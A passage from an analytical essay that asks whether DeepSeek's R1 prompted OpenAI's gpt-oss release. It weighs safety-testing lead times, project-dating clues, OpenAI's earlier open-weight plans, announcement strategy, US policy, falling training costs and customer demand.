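| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

These figures fell most between GPT-4o and o1-preview, both released in 2024. Since then the periods have varied between a few days and three weeks without a clear trend. The figures also measure different things, since GPT-4o's covers a whole programme in which experts tried successive versions of the model, while most of the others cover one organisation's access. None of them includes the developer's internal tests, and many launches are missing because nobody published a duration. Still, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't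 keep up* (2026) reports that testers interviewed in July 2026 also described a decline, in some cases from weeks to days.

Nearly all the recent periods are shorter than the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends, which is at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the gravest risks. R&D World reports that a 2026 US order asks developers to give the government access to certain models "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners. This could lengthen preparation, but the request sets no minimum.

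Open-weight models may need more testing than these figures suggest, because a developer cannot correct or withdraw published weights. OpenAI's experiments in fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful uses, for example, required additional training as well as testing.

### Dating a project from its documents

OpenAI has not published when it began gpt-oss, but its documents contain several clues. Observers often notice the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is June 2024, seven months before R1, which might suggest that the project was already under way in 2024.

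A June 2024 data cutoff is weak evidence that a project began before R1's release. A developer that started in February 2025 could have used a dataset it had assembled the previous summer, or continued training an older base model, and the result would have the same cutoff. The cutoff also cannot serve as a hoop test, because it shows only that pretraining on the finished dataset ended no earlier than June 2024. Ruling out a response to R1 requires evidence that the project had started by January 2025.

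A public statement can show that a company was planning a release by a certain date. On 1 April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, saying the company planned to release an open language model "in the coming months". The plan therefore existed at least 126 days before the release. Llama 4 came out on 5 April and Qwen3 on 28 April, so neither can have caused the plan. Lightcap's statement doesn't show how far the work had gone, since a company could describe a half-trained model or a mere intention in the same words.

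The models that OpenAI chose for comparison give a more precise date. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss would provide more dangerous biological knowledge than existing open-weight models, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran some of the tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on these risks, reports SecureBio's results for gpt-oss and for R1-0528, the updated version of R1. Those results omit Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because both "got released after the SecureBio analysis was complete".

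DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July. Alibaba's original Qwen3 could also reason step by step, but it came out in April, before R1-0528, so it cannot be the model that arrived too late for SecureBio's analysis. SecureBio must therefore have finished that analysis between 28 May and 11 July.

Wallace and colleagues ran all their evaluations on a near-final checkpoint, a saved version of gpt-oss-120b with abilities similar to those of the released model. This checkpoint must have existed by 11 July, 25 days before the release, and may have existed much earlier. SecureBio cannot have finished its tests before R1-0528 came out at the end of May, but the checkpoint it tested could already have been several weeks old by then.

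The paper's reference list gives 16 May 2025 as the access date for the websites of two sources of cybersecurity exercises, and 1 August for another source. These dates suggest that work on the paper had begun by mid-May and continued until days before the release. But the May date does not show that gpt-oss existed then, because authors often copy references from their earlier papers, and METR's account shows that early work for this one used o4-mini.

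Working backwards from the limit of 11 July gives the latest date on which pretraining could have started. The table below allows eight days for SecureBio's tests, which is how long SecureBio later had with GPT-5.5, and 13 days for post-training, the same as for the largest model in *K2-Horizon*. Pretraining would then have had to end by about 20 June.

| H100s used for gpt-oss-120b | Pretraining by the formula | With delays like those of Apertus | Latest start, with delays |
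|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85 days | 126 days | 14 February 2025 |
| 2,048 | 43 days | 63 days | 18 April 2025 |
| 4,096 | 21 days | 32 days | 19 May 2025 |
| 8,192 | 11 days | 16 days | 4 June 2025 |

All four dates fall after R1's release on 20 January, so the claim that R1 prompted the whole project passes the hoop test. On these assumptions, the claim would fail only if OpenAI had trained the model on fewer than about 850 GPUs, which is unlikely for a company of its size when the developers of Olmo 3 had 1,024. The project probably started earlier than the table's dates, which leave no time for choosing a design, failed runs, or the extra training OpenAI did before SecureBio's tests.

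The calculation also assumes that OpenAI decided to publish the weights before it trained the model. If it had trained gpt-oss as a closed model and chosen to publish it later, the time between decision and release could have been much shorter. The documents suggest that it decided early. Wallace and colleagues say they were interested in misuse when OpenAI was "preparing to train and release gpt-oss". The models' sizes also suggest an early decision. OpenAI compressed most of the weights during post-training so that the larger model would fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one on many laptops. A model that fits on a laptop is mainly useful to people who can download it, although small models are also cheaper for a company to run on its own servers.

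These dates rule out most of the possible triggers for the project. Of the eight notable open-weight releases between R1 and gpt-oss counted in the previous section, six came after Lightcap's statement. The last three, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and GLM-4.5, also came after OpenAI had a near-final checkpoint. The triggers still possible are R1 and two releases from March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 and the new version of DeepSeek's V3.

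Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking may still have affected the release by making it easier for OpenAI to approve. In SecureBio's tests, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harmful uses generally scored above R1-0528. When the two newer models appeared "partway through our process", OpenAI added them to its internal comparisons and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in this area, and Wallace and colleagues write that such findings contributed to the decision to release. There were other grounds for approval, since even the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. But if OpenAI would have hesitated without the newer models, its rivals' releases affected whether or when it published a model it had already built.

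The internal comparisons include Qwen3 Thinking, so OpenAI was still running or analysing safety tests after 25 July, within 11 days of the release.

### Why shorter lead times weaken the test

The hoop test eliminates a trigger only when the gap between it and the release is shorter than the minimum lead time. As that minimum falls, more triggers pass. gpt-oss has nine candidate triggers, counting R1. If an open-weight model took at least 100 days to prepare, the test would eliminate the five that came out from 28 April onwards, even without any internal documents. With a minimum of 30 days it would eliminate three, and with ten days only GLM-4.5.

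OpenAI released gpt-oss 197 days after R1 appeared. The work on GPT-4 that OpenAI dates from August 2022 took longer than that, even though a version of the model already existed when the work began. An observer who took this as OpenAI's normal pace would conclude that gpt-oss was already under way when R1 appeared, so R1 would fail the test. At OpenAI's 2025 pace, R1 came early enough to have prompted gpt-oss, with months to spare.

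Faster preparation can also be part of the response. According to The Decoder, people involved in testing o3 said OpenAI wanted quicker releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. If so, a rival's release can shorten the preparation time that an observer would use to judge whether a developer had enough time to respond. The safest figure for a hoop test is therefore the shortest preparation time that was technically possible, although using it makes the test less able to rule anything out.

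An observed lead time can also overstate how long a release takes to prepare. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in June 2025 and again in July, so the time from plan to publication was longer than the preparation required.

The minimum preparation time is shortest for a model that already exists. A company that sells access to a model only has to package the weights and run any extra safety tests it considers necessary. It could publish them within weeks of a rival's release, or within days if it had prepared the files in advance. The length of training would then rule out the rival's release as the reason the company built the model, but not as the reason it published the weights.

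## Plans that existed before the rival's release

A company may consider a release for years before carrying it out. If OpenAI was already thinking of publishing an open-weight model when R1 appeared, R1 did not give it the idea. But OpenAI could have set the plan aside until R1 made it urgent, and without R1 it would then not have published the model that year. An earlier plan therefore rules out a rival as the cause of the decision to release only if the developer would have carried out the plan anyway.

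What matters is how likely the plan was to succeed. Let *p* be the chance that the developer would have published by a certain date without the rival's release, and *q* the chance that it would do so with it. Assume that the rival's release never stops a publication that would otherwise have gone ahead. Once the developer has published, the chance that it would not have done so without the rival is

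1 − *p*/*q*.

Suppose an old plan gave OpenAI a 20 per cent chance of publishing by August 2025, and R1 raised this to 50 per cent. In 100 such cases, OpenAI would publish in 50, and in 20 of those it would have published without R1. If OpenAI does publish, there is therefore a 60 per cent chance that R1 made the difference. If the plan was so advanced that OpenAI already had a 90 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that R1 made the difference is at most 10 per cent, because R1 could not raise the chance of publishing above 100 per cent.

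### A scale for plans

The table ranks the evidence for a plan by how far the developer had gone before the rival acted. The percentages are rough guesses at *p* over about six months, and readers can substitute their own.

| What existed before the rival's release | Chance of publication anyway | What the rival could still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| An idea discussed | 10% | Almost everything |
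| A stated intention | 20% | Almost everything except the wish to publish |
| A named team and budget | 50% | The date, the model, and sometimes whether to publish |
| A trained model meant for publication | 80% | The date, licence and price |
| A public date | 90% | The date, usually by days or weeks |

Discussion is weak evidence of a plan because companies discuss many things they never do. A chief executive's stated intention is stronger evidence, since the chief executive can direct staff to act on it, but it is easy to state and to drop. A named team and budget are much stronger evidence because the company has committed engineers and chips that it could have used on other projects.

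A trained model is much weaker evidence of a plan to release its weights if the developer built it to sell access. OpenAI considered publishing the weights of GPT-3, its main language model of 2020, but still had not done so when R1 appeared years later. Announcing a release date makes a plan embarrassing to abandon, though developers do miss such dates.

### OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023

The earliest relevant plan is in an email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to the company's board on 1 October 2022 (passage reproduced in Willison 2026). Altman proposed creating and releasing a language model with roughly GPT-3's ability that could run on consumer hardware, and he wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion that August. Altman wrote that such a release would discourage others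 from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money.

This is a stated intention on the scale. Altman mentioned no team, budget or date, and said the board would discuss open source further at its next meeting.

Text messages from the same year show that OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how aggressively to pursue open source. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes an exchange between Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and was not doing enough "to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to give developers more of OpenAI's technology, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing something out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" just because Stability AI was about to publish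 a similar model. Heath gives neither the month nor the product, so the messages may concern a different model from the one in Altman's email.

OpenAI did not publish the model that Altman had proposed, and after its rivals' releases it could no longer be first. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and Stability AI opened its own language models that April, as Cointelegraph's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is releasing an open-source AI model* (2023) notes.

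On 15 May 2023, The Information (2023), a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was preparing a new open-source language model as "open-source alternatives to ChatGPT multiply". According to Reuters' *OpenAI readies new open-source AI model*, the report came from one person with knowledge of the plan. Rajesh (2023) adds that OpenAI was unlikely to release anything that could compete with GPT, its main line of models. The plan could have been the one from 2022, either continued or revived, or a new one.

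Within about three weeks, a second account made the plan look less advanced. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023) describes a meeting between Altman and about 20 software developers. Altman told them that OpenAI was considering open-sourcing GPT-3, but he doubted that many people or companies could run such a large model. That objection would not apply to the model in the 2022 email, which was meant to run on consumer hardware. Altman may have been discussing a separate plan, or the difficulty of running large models may not have been the main obstacle.

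Habib's notes also list OpenAI's plans for developers in 2023 and 2024. Its top priority was a cheaper and faster GPT-4, and a shortage of GPUs was delaying many of its short-term plans. The list contains no open-weight model, but it covers only OpenAI's paid API. Habib's company later removed the notes from its website, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Updates*.

The plan next appeared in the press that July, after Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most businesses use it for free. The Information's headline was "Pressure Grows on OpenAI to Respond to Meta's Challenge". *OpenAI Steps Up Work on ‘G3PO’ Open-Source LLM to Compete with Meta* (2023), a summary of that report, gives the project's codename, G3PO, but no release date, and suggests that Llama 2 might speed the project up. A codename implies that someone was working on the model, so G3PO may have been somewhere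 between a stated intention and a funded project. Another summary, *Open AI secretly develops an open-source model*, from the newsletter AI Valley, attributes the delay to a small team that was busy with an app store and a personalised assistant. The newsletter is a weak source, but its explanation resembles the one Altman gave in 2025.

OpenAI already had an open-weight project under way when Meta released Llama 2, and journalists expected a response, but OpenAI published no open-weight language model for another two years. If gpt-oss counts as a successful prediction of the theory that OpenAI responds to open-weight rivals, the lack of a quick response to Llama 2 should count as a failed one. The delay also counts against the theory that OpenAI's existing plans would have led to a release without outside pressure.

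In a Reddit Q&A in autumn 2024, Altman again hinted that OpenAI might open-source more of its work, according to Benzinga's *This Is What OpenAI's Sam Altman Had To Say*. The hint was at most another statement of intent.

The length of the delay gives a rough estimate of *p*. Suppose that a plan has the same chance of reaching publication on every day, and that nothing is known in advance about how large that chance is. If all constant rates were equally plausible at the start, a plan that has gone *T* days without a release has a chance of

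*t*/(*T* + *t*)

of producing one in the next *t* days. R1 came out 842 days after Altman's email, and gpt-oss followed 197 days later. The chance of a release in those 197 days was therefore 197/1,039, or 19 per cent. Starting from the May 2023 report raises it to 24 per cent.

With *p* at about 20 per cent, the old plans are consistent with a chance of up to 80 per cent that OpenAI would not have published by August 2025 without R1. The true figure depends on how much R1 raised OpenAI's chance of publishing. If OpenAI had a funded but secret open-weight project in late 2024, *p* would be much higher and the upper limit much lower.

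### A plan aimed at another rival

The 2022 email makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's interest in open weights to R1, since Altman had proposed publishing them more than two years before R1's release. But his proposal was also competitive, because he planned the release to get ahead of Stability AI. The email therefore supports the broader claim that rivals shaped OpenAI's thinking about open weights, whether or not they had already published their own.

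The email from OpenAI's chief executive to the board is strong evidence that competitors influenced the company's plans in 2022. If they had no influence, he would be unlikely to give the board a competitive reason for a release. Lawyers choose court exhibits to help their case, so other emails may have given other reasons, but one competitive reason is enough to show some influence.

OpenAI removed open source from the mission in its certificate of incorporation in 2022, the year of the email, according to Altman's account in KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial in which the email emerged. This timing makes it less likely that OpenAI was simply acting on its founding commitment to openness.

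The evidence is weaker for 2025 because the purpose Altman described largely no longer applied. In October 2022, releasing a free model as good as GPT-3 might have discouraged others from building their own. By the end of 2024, Björkegren's list already had 18 major open-weight releases, so OpenAI could hardly hope to keep competitors from entering the market. It might still have wanted to win back developers who were using those models. Both motives are competitive, but a company that releases a model to keep rivals out may behave differently from one that does so to catch up with them.

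A rival's release can also remove the reason for a plan to pre-empt it. Stability AI's language models and LLaMA may have made OpenAI less likely to carry out the 2022 plan, contrary to the assumption behind the formula 1 − *p*/*q*. The May 2023 report, published after both releases, suggests that they did not end OpenAI's interest. Still, an observer who looks only for releases prompted by rivals will miss any plans that were dropped because a rival published first.

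### What changed in early 2025

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. He replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone there agreed and it was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025). In the same session, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, mentioned the possibility of open-sourcing older models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

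These answers describe an idea under discussion, the lowest stage on the scale. They would be surprising if OpenAI already had a team building an open-weight model, though Altman could have had reasons to hide it. They came after R1, so they do not show whether the discussion began before it.

On 18 February, Altman asked his followers on X what OpenAI's "next open source project" should be. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025) lists the two choices as a small model about as capable as o3-mini and the best model that could run on a phone. If the question was sincere, OpenAI still had not decided the model's approximate size four weeks after R1's release.

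OpenAI committed to releasing an open-weight model on 31 March. *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (Singh, 2025) reports that Altman promised a model with reasoning abilities but said the company still had "some decisions to make". OpenAI planned to consult developers first and let them try early prototypes later. Altman wrote in the announcement that the company had been thinking about such a release "for a long time but other priorities took precedence".

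The first half of that statement fits the record, since Altman had written to the board 30 months earlier. In the second half, he concedes that this long-standing interest had not been enough to produce a release. Something must have raised the project's priority or lowered that of the competing work, and he does not say what.

R1 is an obvious candidate for what changed OpenAI's priorities. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, recalls Altman admitting in January that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. But R1 had been out for eleven days, and was already famous, when Altman said that open weights were not the top priority. If R1 did change OpenAI's priorities, the change took longer than that, which is plausible for a large company whose leaders disagreed.

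Goldman's interviews point to other causes, including customers who wanted to run models on their own equipment. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, saw the plan more as an admission that the market was changing than as a big reaction to DeepSeek. But Rao was judging from outside OpenAI, and he also thought DeepSeek had shown that Chinese companies were no longer behind.

OpenAI may also have given the open-weight model higher priority because other projects had finished. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which could have freed staff and chips. A record of when OpenAI assigned people to the open-weight project, and what they had worked on before, would help to distinguish this explanation from a response to R1.

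By 23 April the project had a named leader, Aidan Clark, although TechCrunch's *OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming open AI model best in class* (2025) cited sources who said it was still in its "very early stages". In the public record, OpenAI therefore went from discussing the idea to staffing the project within three months, all of them after R1. One would expect this timing if R1 had revived a dormant plan, but also if customer demand or the end of other work had done so in the same months.

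### Why announcements can mislead

A company may announce a product early to influence customers and competitors, so an announcement can overstate how far a plan has gone. Companies often fail to deliver what they announced. Economists have studied early announcements since at least 1986, when Farrell and Saloner analysed goods that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. In such markets, an early lead in users can be hard to overcome. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) explain that an announcement helps a company that is behind because some customers delay buying, which slows the growth of the rival's user base.

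Developers adapt a popular open-weight model and write software for it, which makes it more useful to the next developer. Someone choosing what to build on in April 2025 might have waited for OpenAI's model instead of using R1. The models were free, so OpenAI stood to gain users and influence rather than immediate sales.

Announcements can also discourage competitors from entering a market. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, models a company that knows whether it can bring out a new product, but its potential competitors do not know this. A company that has no product can gain by making the same announcement as one that does. Haan shows that such false announcements, known as vaporware, can occur in equilibrium, where no company would do better by changing its strategy alone.

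*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) models when an established company would bluff. In the model, neither the company nor its potential rival is sure how large the market for a new product will be. An announcement can stimulate demand and can also affect whether the rival enters.

- A company that forecasts the market poorly and gains little demand from announcing prefers vaporware. It announces the product even if it may not intend to develop it.
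- A company that forecasts well but gains little demand prefers "suddenware". It keeps quiet about a product it is really developing, so that its silence makes the market look unpromising to the rival.
- A company that forecasts well and gains a lot of demand announces its plans truthfully.

Suddenware makes plans hard to date, because OpenAI's lack of public statements in 2024 does not show that it had no project. Vaporware is also a problem, since a public promise may have no project behind it. An anonymous leak, such as the one behind the May 2023 report, can serve the same purpose as an announcement and is easier to disown. Private documents are less open to this doubt. Altman could not have deterred Stability AI with an email meant only for OpenAI's board, so he had no reason of that kind to exaggerate his intentions.

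OpenAI announced an open-weight model on 31 March 2025 and published gpt-oss 127 days later. The announcement came very early in the project. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) reports that the model was still under development, that OpenAI had given no launch date, and that it was using a form on its website to ask developers which features they wanted. Collecting such advice is a good reason to announce early, even without a competitor.

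Meta may still have influenced the date of OpenAI's announcement, even if R1, or no rival at all, prompted the decision to publish the model. On the day of the announcement, Altman mocked a condition in Meta's licence that excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users, and promised that OpenAI's model would have no such rule. Goldman reported the day after the announcement that Meta was due to release Llama 4 by the end of April. Llama 4 came out too late to have caused OpenAI's plan, but a company can prepare an announcement in a day, and OpenAI had reason to make this one before Meta's model arrived.

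## Policy, costs and demand as other explanations

OpenAI's earlier plans do not explain why it acted on them in 2025. A rival's release could be the reason, but so could a common cause that affected both developers. A common cause can produce releases months apart as well as close together. Suppose that on 1 March a government lifts a ban on publishing weights. One developer has a finished model and publishes it in April, while another has to train one first and publishes in September. The second release comes five months later only because that developer needed more time, but an observer who didn't know about the ban would probably call it a response to the first.

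A change in policy, costs or demand must meet three conditions to explain a developer's release decision. It must have happened, or at least become foreseeable, before the decision. It must have changed what the developer could do or stood to gain. It should also have influenced other developers in the same position, so a good explanation lets us predict who else would act.

### US policy

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI. It was one of 78 executive actions revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss 197 days after both events, so the interval gives no reason to prefer either as an explanation.

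The revocation is a rival explanation for gpt-oss that happens to share R1's date. It was not a common cause of the two releases, because DeepSeek had already trained R1, but it could be a common cause of several American releases later that year. Qi mentions the revocation and describes Biden's order as "a partial delay mechanism", but credits R1 alone with accelerating the market in 2025. If the order had delayed releases, revoking it would also have sped them up.

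The order's text gives little reason to think it delayed gpt-oss. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government how they trained very large models, how they protected the weights, and what safety tests found (Federal Register, 2023). It set no waiting period and did not prohibit publication. Unless officials chose another limit, it applied to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, so the 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b come to at most 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirteenth of the limit. OpenAI may still have had to report on larger models.

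US officials had also accepted open weights well before the revocation. Biden's order asked the Commerce Department to study them, and the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published the results on 30 July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. FedScoop quotes its advice that the government "should not restrict" the availability of weights "at this time". The report names seven developers that had already published weights, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI could have done the same in 2024.

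The revocation could still have mattered by changing what companies expected. NTIA's *Recommendations* kept open the option of restricting future models, possibly under export law. Björkegren notes that the Biden administration had asked AI companies to secure their weights, and that proposals to ban the publication of the most powerful models circulated widely. A company might hesitate to start an open-weight programme that the government could later stop, or it might hurry to publish before a ban. Removing the threat could therefore have either encouraged or delayed releases.

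Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so once he won the election in November 2024, companies could expect its end, well before he revoked it on 20 January 2025. If OpenAI had assigned staff to an open-weight model that November or December, this would favour policy over R1 as the explanation. There is no public record of such a step. Eleven days after the revocation, Altman was still saying that open weights were not the company's highest priority.

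Three days after taking office, Trump ordered officials to produce an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI policies, has a section on encouraging open-weight models. It describes them as having "geostrategic value" and notes that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to the developer of a closed model. But it leaves the decision to publish to each developer. The measures it recommends would make computing power easier to obtain, give researchers more access to models and data, and help small businesses adopt open models. None of them requires or pays a company to publish weights.

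Trump's AI plan came 114 days after OpenAI announced its open-weight model and at least 12 days after a near-final checkpoint existed, so it cannot have caused the decision to publish or the model's basic design. The model launched 13 days after the plan, which could have affected the launch date or how OpenAI presented the release. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes the plan's support for open weights as unexpected. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had scheduled the launch around the plan, although companies sometimes learn of such plans early.

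Similar wording in the plan and in OpenAI's publicity would prove little, because OpenAI was already presenting open weights as part of a contest with China almost four months before the plan. Goldman quotes a post from 31 March in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that a balance between open and closed models was needed for "U.S.-led democratic AI" to prevail over China's.

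R1 may also have influenced the plan, which directs officials to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. If R1 led the government to encourage American open models, and this encouragement brought gpt-oss forward, an analyst who treats the plan as a separate explanation will underestimate R1's effect. The revocation does not raise this problem, since Trump had promised it long before R1 appeared.

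### Falling costs

Better algorithms and data make it cheaper each year to train a model of a given ability. Two developers with different budgets can therefore afford the same ability at different times, without either influencing the other. If the cost falls by a factor *r* each year and the budgets *B*₁ and *B*₂ stay fixed, the smaller developer can afford the model later by

gap in years = ln(*B*₁/*B*₂) ÷ ln *r*.

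If costs fall threefold each year and one budget is twice the other, the gap between releases is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 0.63 years. That is about 230 days, close to the 197 days between R1 and gpt-oss. A budget ratio of about 1.8 would give 197 days.

The threefold rate is a common figure, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that roughly agree on it. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a fourfold yearly improvement. The third source, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models rather than training them. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold coming from better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines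 an estimate of this kind with three based on training and gets about 2.5-fold a year.

Training costs matter more here, because the developer of an open-weight model pays to train it, while users can pay to run it themselves. The best current estimate of the improvement in training is higher than threefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho puts it at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the least compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls about sixtyfold a year.

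| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Gap if one budget is twice the other | Budget ratio that gives 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end of Epoch AI's range | 365 days | 1.5 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli, mainly running costs | 275 days | 1.6 |
| 3-fold | common figure | 230 days | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 110 days | 3.5 |
| 50-fold | high end of Epoch AI's range | 65 days | 8.3 |
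| 60-fold | MIRI | 62 days | 9.1 |

At the best current estimate of how fast costs fall, the gap for a twofold difference in budgets drops from 230 days to 110. Falling costs could still explain an interval of 197 days if one budget were 3.5 times the other. Without independent evidence on budgets, they can fit almost any interval from a few weeks to a year, so the apparent match at the threefold rate is not evidence that costs were the cause.

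The range is wide because few developers disclose their training compute, so the estimates use only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and finds yearly reductions in training compute from twofold to 400-fold, with a median near tenfold. Pairs released close together can give absurd results. Epoch AI's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell that much every month, the reduction over a year would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

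Two of the formula's assumptions are also doubtful. The first is that budgets stay fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. If both budgets triple and costs fall tenfold each year, the gap for a twofold difference shrinks to 74 days. The second assumption is that every developer improves at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 could have come from two changes that help more at larger scales. A developer with less compute would benefit less from them, and might take longer to catch up than the formula predicts.

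Some of the measured fall in costs also comes from developers' influence on one another, including through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If a developer catches up by distilling a rival's model, or by using methods the rival has published, its release could not have happened at that time without the rival. The release therefore meets the definition of a competitive response, even if rivalry was not the motive.

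For gpt-oss, the larger problem is the order of release. The formula predicts that the richer developer will publish first, but OpenAI was richer than DeepSeek and published second. OpenAI already had reasoning models as capable as R1 when R1 came out. It was also not waiting for the cost of training to fall. Training gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, and Goldman reports that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion when it announced the model. The formula suits a smaller developer catching up with a larger one, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1.

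Technical progress affected what OpenAI could publish. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, the version that runs on many laptops, scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, though it was trained with about the same amount of compute. In 2022, Altman had proposed a model for consumer hardware with roughly GPT-3's ability, and by 2025 OpenAI could offer a much better one. This made the project more attractive, but gradual progress does not explain why OpenAI committed to it in March 2025 rather than six months earlier or later.

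### Customers and other rivals

The industry figures Goldman interviewed gave demand from businesses as one reason for OpenAI's change of course. Naveen Rao of Databricks gave the examples of a financial company that does not want customer data to leave its own systems and a manufacturer that wants AI in factory equipment with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, pointed out that OpenAI could not fully serve such customers with cloud-only models. An open-weight model would let it offer both kinds, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma.

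Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* reports that Chirag Dekate of the research firm Gartner said most businesses begin experimenting with open-weight models because they tend to be cheaper to run. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, three of the five most popular language models were open.

This demand reached OpenAI and existed before its decision. In July 2024, NTIA was already listing the ability to use a model without sharing data as a benefit of open weights. But a need that had existed for years does not explain a change in early 2025 unless it grew sharply at about that time. OpenAI's sales records could show such growth, for example as a rise in the number of customers it lost because it had no model they could run themselves, but the interviews give no such figures.

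Meeting demand for local models also did not require a public release, because OpenAI could have licensed the weights privately to banks and manufacturers for a fee. A free public release makes more sense as a way to win over independent developers. Matthieu Lavergne, an investor quoted by Tech Brew, argued that a company whose models reach more developers has more potential customers for its paid products.

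Some of the demand may depend on rivals. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* reports that startups were using Alibaba's Qwen models while larger companies hesitated to adopt Chinese ones. If the best open models had been American, the larger companies would have had less need for one from OpenAI. Chinese releases may therefore have helped create the demand that OpenAI's model met, in which case demand and competitive response overlap as explanations.

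Goldman also reports that OpenAI found it harder to justify an entirely closed approach as its lead over competitors narrowed. This explanation involves competition, but not only from R1. A company with a large lead loses a lot of revenue by giving away a strong model, but much less once rivals offer something almost as good for free. Each new rival model reduces that loss a little further, so R1 could have been the last of many models to reduce it without having reduced it the most.

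Meta had a stronger claim than DeepSeek to be OpenAI's main open-weight rival in the West. Rao called it the "standard-bearer for open-source AI" there and said that OpenAI would have to compete with it to gain influence among developers. David Schubmehl, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Tech Brew that OpenAI was probably feeling pressure from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Google together. But Llama had been available since 2023, so pressure from Meta, like customer demand, does not explain the timing. Llama 4's upcoming release could explain only the date of OpenAI's announcement, since the company was already discussing open weights in January. The evidence about Meta weakens the claim about R1 but supports the broader claim that open-weight releases influence one another.

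### Comparing developers

One way to separate these causes is to compare developers that faced the same policy and costs. Anthropic is the closest match to OpenAI because it is also an American company with closed models and many business customers. It published no weights in the same period, so R1, policy, costs and demand were not enough to make every such company publish. The comparison suggests that something particular to OpenAI mattered, such as its earlier plans or its consumer business, but it doesn't show what prompted those plans.

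Economists often formalise such comparisons as a difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group).

The subtraction removes anything that changed both groups equally, such as a fall in costs. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, and researchers usually check this by seeing whether they moved in parallel beforehand. When there are few releases, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Suppose one counts the open-weight language models released in the 197 days before R1 and the 197 days after it, including the day of gpt-oss. OpenAI went from none to one and Anthropic stayed at none, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of one release. Meta went from three (Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) to one (Llama 4), so comparing OpenAI with Meta gives an estimated effect of three releases,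 although OpenAI made only one.

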